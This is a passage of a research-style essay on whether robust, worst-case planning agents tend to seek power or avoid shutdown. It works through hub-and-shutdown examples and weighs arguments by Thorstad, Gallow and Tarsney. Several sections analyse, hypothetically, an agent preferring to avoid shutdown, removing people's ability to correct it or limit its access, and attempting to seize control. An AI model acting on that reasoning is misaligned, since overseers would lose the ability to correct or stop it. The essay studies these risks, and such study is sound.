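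Let $F_\pi$ contain every record of discounted visits that policy π could produce under some member of the uncertainty set. If r lists the rewards of the states, the robust value of starting with action a is

$$W_a(r) = \max_{\pi \text{ starts with } a} \;\; \min_{f \in F_\pi} \; f \cdot r$$

Let φ swap matching pairs of states. Suppose that every policy π′ starting with a′ has a counterpart π starting with a that is no more uncertain once the states are swapped, meaning that $F_\pi \subseteq \varphi(F_{\pi'})$. The counterpart's worst case under the swapped rewards is then at least as good as the worst case of π′ under the original ones, so $W_a(\varphi r) \ge W_{a'}(r)$ for every r. Swapping twice changes nothing, so $W_a(r) \ge W_{a'}(\varphi r)$ as well. If r strictly favours a′, it follows that

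$$W_a(\varphi r) \;\ge\; W_{a'}(r) \;>\; W_a(r) \;\ge\; W_{a'}(\varphi r)$$

and φr strictly favours a. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule with this property retargetable. One of their general propositions then completes the argument: at least as many permutations favour a as favour a′.

The condition holds if the swap leaves the uncertainty about the matched routes unchanged. Extra routes on the larger side don't break the condition if they give the adversary no new ways to interfere with the matched routes, because adding policies never lowers a maximum. The condition also holds if the larger side is less uncertain than the smaller one. It can fail only if the larger side is more uncertain in some respect.

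For example, suppose that whichever of the three places the agent heads for, it may fail to arrive with a probability of up to 0.2, and gets nothing if it fails. In the worst case every value falls by a fifth, and the hub is still the better choice in four of the six orders. Now suppose instead that the adversary may close one of the two rooms but can't affect the switched-off state. It closes the better room, so the hub is the better choice only when the switched-off state is worth 0, which happens in two of the six orders.

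With a rectangular set, the robust policy is optimal for a single pessimistic model, but applying the original theorem to that model does not avoid the extra condition. The theorem requires the dynamics to stay fixed when the rewards are permuted, and here they change because the adversary closes whichever room is worth more.

### Four exits and a shutdown state

A larger invented example shows how much uncertainty it takes to reverse the tendency. An agent can shut down permanently or go to a hub with k exits, each leading to a room where it stays forever. The rewards of the k rooms and of the shutdown state are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows these rewards and maximises its worst-case average reward. An adversary may close up to G exits, and the agent sees which ones are open before it picks one.

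The adversary closes the G best exits, so the hub is worth the (G + 1)th highest reward among its rooms. The agent therefore goes to the hub unless the shutdown state ranks among the top G + 1 of all k + 1 places. Shutdown is equally likely to have any rank, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{hub}) = 1 - \frac{G+1}{k+1} = \frac{k-G}{k+1}$$

The table gives this probability for four exits. In the second row, the adversary may use one of its G closures on the shutdown state, which leaves nothing for an agent that chose to shut down.

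| What the adversary may close | G = 0 | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exits or the shutdown state | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If shutdown is safe, two possible closures are enough to make the agent usually prefer shutdown. The figures in the top row are also the hub's average worst-case value, which is its POWER when we replace optimal values with robust ones. Shutdown keeps a POWER of 0.5, so with two closures it has more POWER than the hub. But if the agent is also uncertain about what will happen when it shuts down, worst-case planning makes it go to the hub every time.

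Adding exits makes the agent more likely to go to the hub if the number of closures is fixed. With 100 exits and one closure, the agent goes there with probability 0.98, and the adversary needs 50 closures to bring this below one half. Adding exits has much less effect if the adversary can halve the reward behind every exit. With k exits, the probability is then 0.5k/(k + 1), which is below one half for every k. The agent is also less likely to go to the hub if it has to choose an exit without knowing which one is open. With two exits and one closure, the probability is 0.20 in that case, compared with 0.33 if the agent sees which exit is open before choosing.

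These probabilities average over reward functions, whereas the original theorem covers the permutations of each reward function separately. That stronger claim fails if the adversary can close even one exit. Suppose one of the five places is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. With known dynamics, the hub is better than shutdown in four of the five arrangements. If the adversary can close one exit, it closes the valuable one, so the hub never beats shutdown, and shutdown wins when it is the valuable place. If instead one place is worth 0 and the other four are worth 1, the hub is worth 1 whichever exit the adversary closes, so shutdown never wins.

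Ignorance can have a similar effect without an adversary, as Turner and colleagues show in an appendix. In their example, an agent can go left or right. On the left, half of the available actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number, and all the other actions lead to the third. An agent that has explored for any reasonable time will know how to reach both states on the left but only one on the right. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the left is worth 2/3 on average to this agent and to one that knows everything, while the right is worth 1/2 to this agent and 3/4 to the other. Turner and colleagues propose measuring a limited agent's power by the policies it would actually find, and by that measure the agent has more power on the left.

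### Removing the threat instead

The agent can sometimes reduce the adversary's powers, which we have so far treated as fixed. At the hub, it might wedge a door open or stop whoever could close one. With no threat, the hub is worth the highest reward among its k rooms, which averages k/(k + 1). If the adversary can close G doors, the hub's average value falls to (k − G)/(k + 1). Removing the threat is therefore worth G/(k + 1) on average, which is 0.2 for four exits and one closure. To gain as much by adding exits instead, the agent would need five more.

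An averaging planner has the same incentive, but in proportion to the probability of the threat. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will close its best exit, removing the threat is worth 0.002 to it on average. The worst-case planner values removal at 0.2 as long as it considers the closure possible at all. Pessimism can therefore make an agent value the hub less but value control over it more.

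A safe alternative weakens the incentive. If the agent can still choose shutdown, removing the threat of one closure is worth 0.13 on average instead of 0.2, because shutdown is sometimes better than the hub. The loss from a closure also depends on the agent's goals: it is small if the agent likes nearly all the rooms equally, but the agent may lose everything if it cares about only one.

Whether removing a threat takes power away from anyone depends on where the threat comes from. An agent that clears snow from a doorway disempowers nobody. But if the threat is a decision people might make, such as correcting the agent or limiting its access, removing it means taking that decision away from them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, leaves open when seeking power for oneself involves disempowering others. He gives the example of friends ordering a pizza together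 who will all go along with whatever anyone suggests. Each of them has complete power over the toppings without reducing the others' power. People who want different things and don't defer to each other can't all have complete power over the same choice.

The worst-case rule can also discourage interference, because the agent may be unsure how people will respond. Suppose that trying to stop somebody from closing one exit might provoke them into closing two. With four exits, interfering would lower the hub's average worst-case value from 0.6 to 0.4, so on average the agent does better by leaving the person alone. Cohen and Hutter's agent would be even more reluctant to take such an unprecedented action. If the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, the agent may be able to reduce it just by observing.

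### What the critics dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems would not establish a threat to humanity even for agents that know their environment. He separates three easily confused claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is the strongest. As an example, he says that money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

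His first objection is that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown. They help explain why people couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but they don't show that an agent would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they present this as an extrapolation, not a theorem.

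Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose own formal work finds some tendency to preserve options. Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He adds that preferring to keep options is not the same as preferring to make them as likely as possible to remain. The hub example doesn't affect the first point, but it complicates the second for worst-case planners, because removing a possible closure ensures that an option remains, and they may value that highly.

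Thorstad next objects with a hypothetical case in which designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Dreamland contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With 100 states in Dreamland, four exits at the hub and independent rewards as before, the agent would choose Dreamland 96% of the time. If it must plan for one closed exit at the hub, it would choose the hub in only about one in 900 cases.

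Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems two unattractive answers. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead value all the states in Dreamland alike because they are much the same, counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Treating Dreamland as a single place brings its share back down to 20%.

A defender could reply that the count should include only differences the agent might care about. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards there depend only on which items the player is carrying, such as keys and swords, so thousands of screens that differ in other ways add nothing to the count. The reply seems right, but it makes the result depend on which features of the world an agent's goals can refer to, which the theorems don't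 specify.

The most important objection is that an agent pursues the goals it has, however many permutations of those goals would favour something else. Thorstad imagines deciding whether to help an old lady cross the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added as options, most permutations favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues that an intelligent agent with a reasonable upbringing need not be lucky to prefer being shut down over disempowering humanity.

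Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. So the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how far training can be trusted to exclude bad goals. The objection applies equally to the robust version. Neither the 0.8 for known dynamics nor the 0.4 for two possible closures is the probability that an actual system would resist being shut down.

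### A partial defence

Tarsney defends a narrower claim against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a decision tree with finitely many branches. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution in which swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change their probability, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He measures power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about.

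If one choice makes available everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to take it. If the choice extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so. Staying alive usually meets the first condition, provided the agent could survive and do nothing. So does gathering free information, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

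Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank them all in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first choice, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second choice, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

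Tarsney thinks the results would predict more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few alternatives could compete with that, whatever the agent wanted. The results might predict very little in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more of it is risky.

A worst-case planner has an additional reason to want absolute power, because the adversary could then no longer affect the outcome. But it also judges an attempt to gain that power by its worst case. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6, and an attempt to gain control is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent thinks the chance of success is between 0.5 and 0.9. If it averages evenly over that range, it values the attempt at 0.7 and goes ahead, but if it plans for the worst case, it values the attempt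 at 0.5 and stays where it is. A worst-case planner would make the attempt, however, if it thought others might soon reduce the value of its present position to 0.4.

### Optimal policies and trained systems

All of these calculations describe agents that plan perfectly by some rule. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

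Turner and Tadepalli try to bring the theory closer to trained systems by applying it to the training process. They treat training as a function that takes a reward setting and returns a distribution over policies, and ask whether permuting the reward setting can redirect the resulting behaviour. Suppose a learning algorithm playing *Montezuma's Revenge* can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three other rooms, one of which contains a sword. If keys earn more reward than swords, the trained player may stay in the first room. If it does, swapping the two rewards trains a player that leaves. So at least as many of the permuted settings produce players that leave as produce players that stay.

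This works only if the algorithm can find the sword. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward outside that room could have changed what it did. They expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and therefore to show stronger tendencies. They acknowledge that it is speculation that a real system's goals would follow its reward settings in this way. Rewards change a network during training, but the finished network need not have the goal of obtaining them. Thorstad thinks many of his objections also apply to results that extend the original model. He includes a 2023 paper on trained agents by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar among these.

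An experimenter could test the robust version directly by training agents on the hub and shutdown example with many random reward settings. Without closures, about 80% of well-trained agents with four exits should go to the hub. If an opponent closes the best two exits in every training run, about 40% should go there, and letting the opponent block shutdown as well should raise that share. The experimenter could also let agents give up some reward to disable the opponent, and measure how much they will give up for control.

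Pessimism during training might matter more than pessimism in the finished policy. The learners that stayed at the near end of the RiverSwim chain had almost no experience of the large reward at the far end, so moving that reward would have barely changed their behaviour. In that respect they resemble DQN in the first room. If a designer relied on such pessimism to keep an agent from seeking power, the agent would also be hard to direct towards anything new, including useful tasks.
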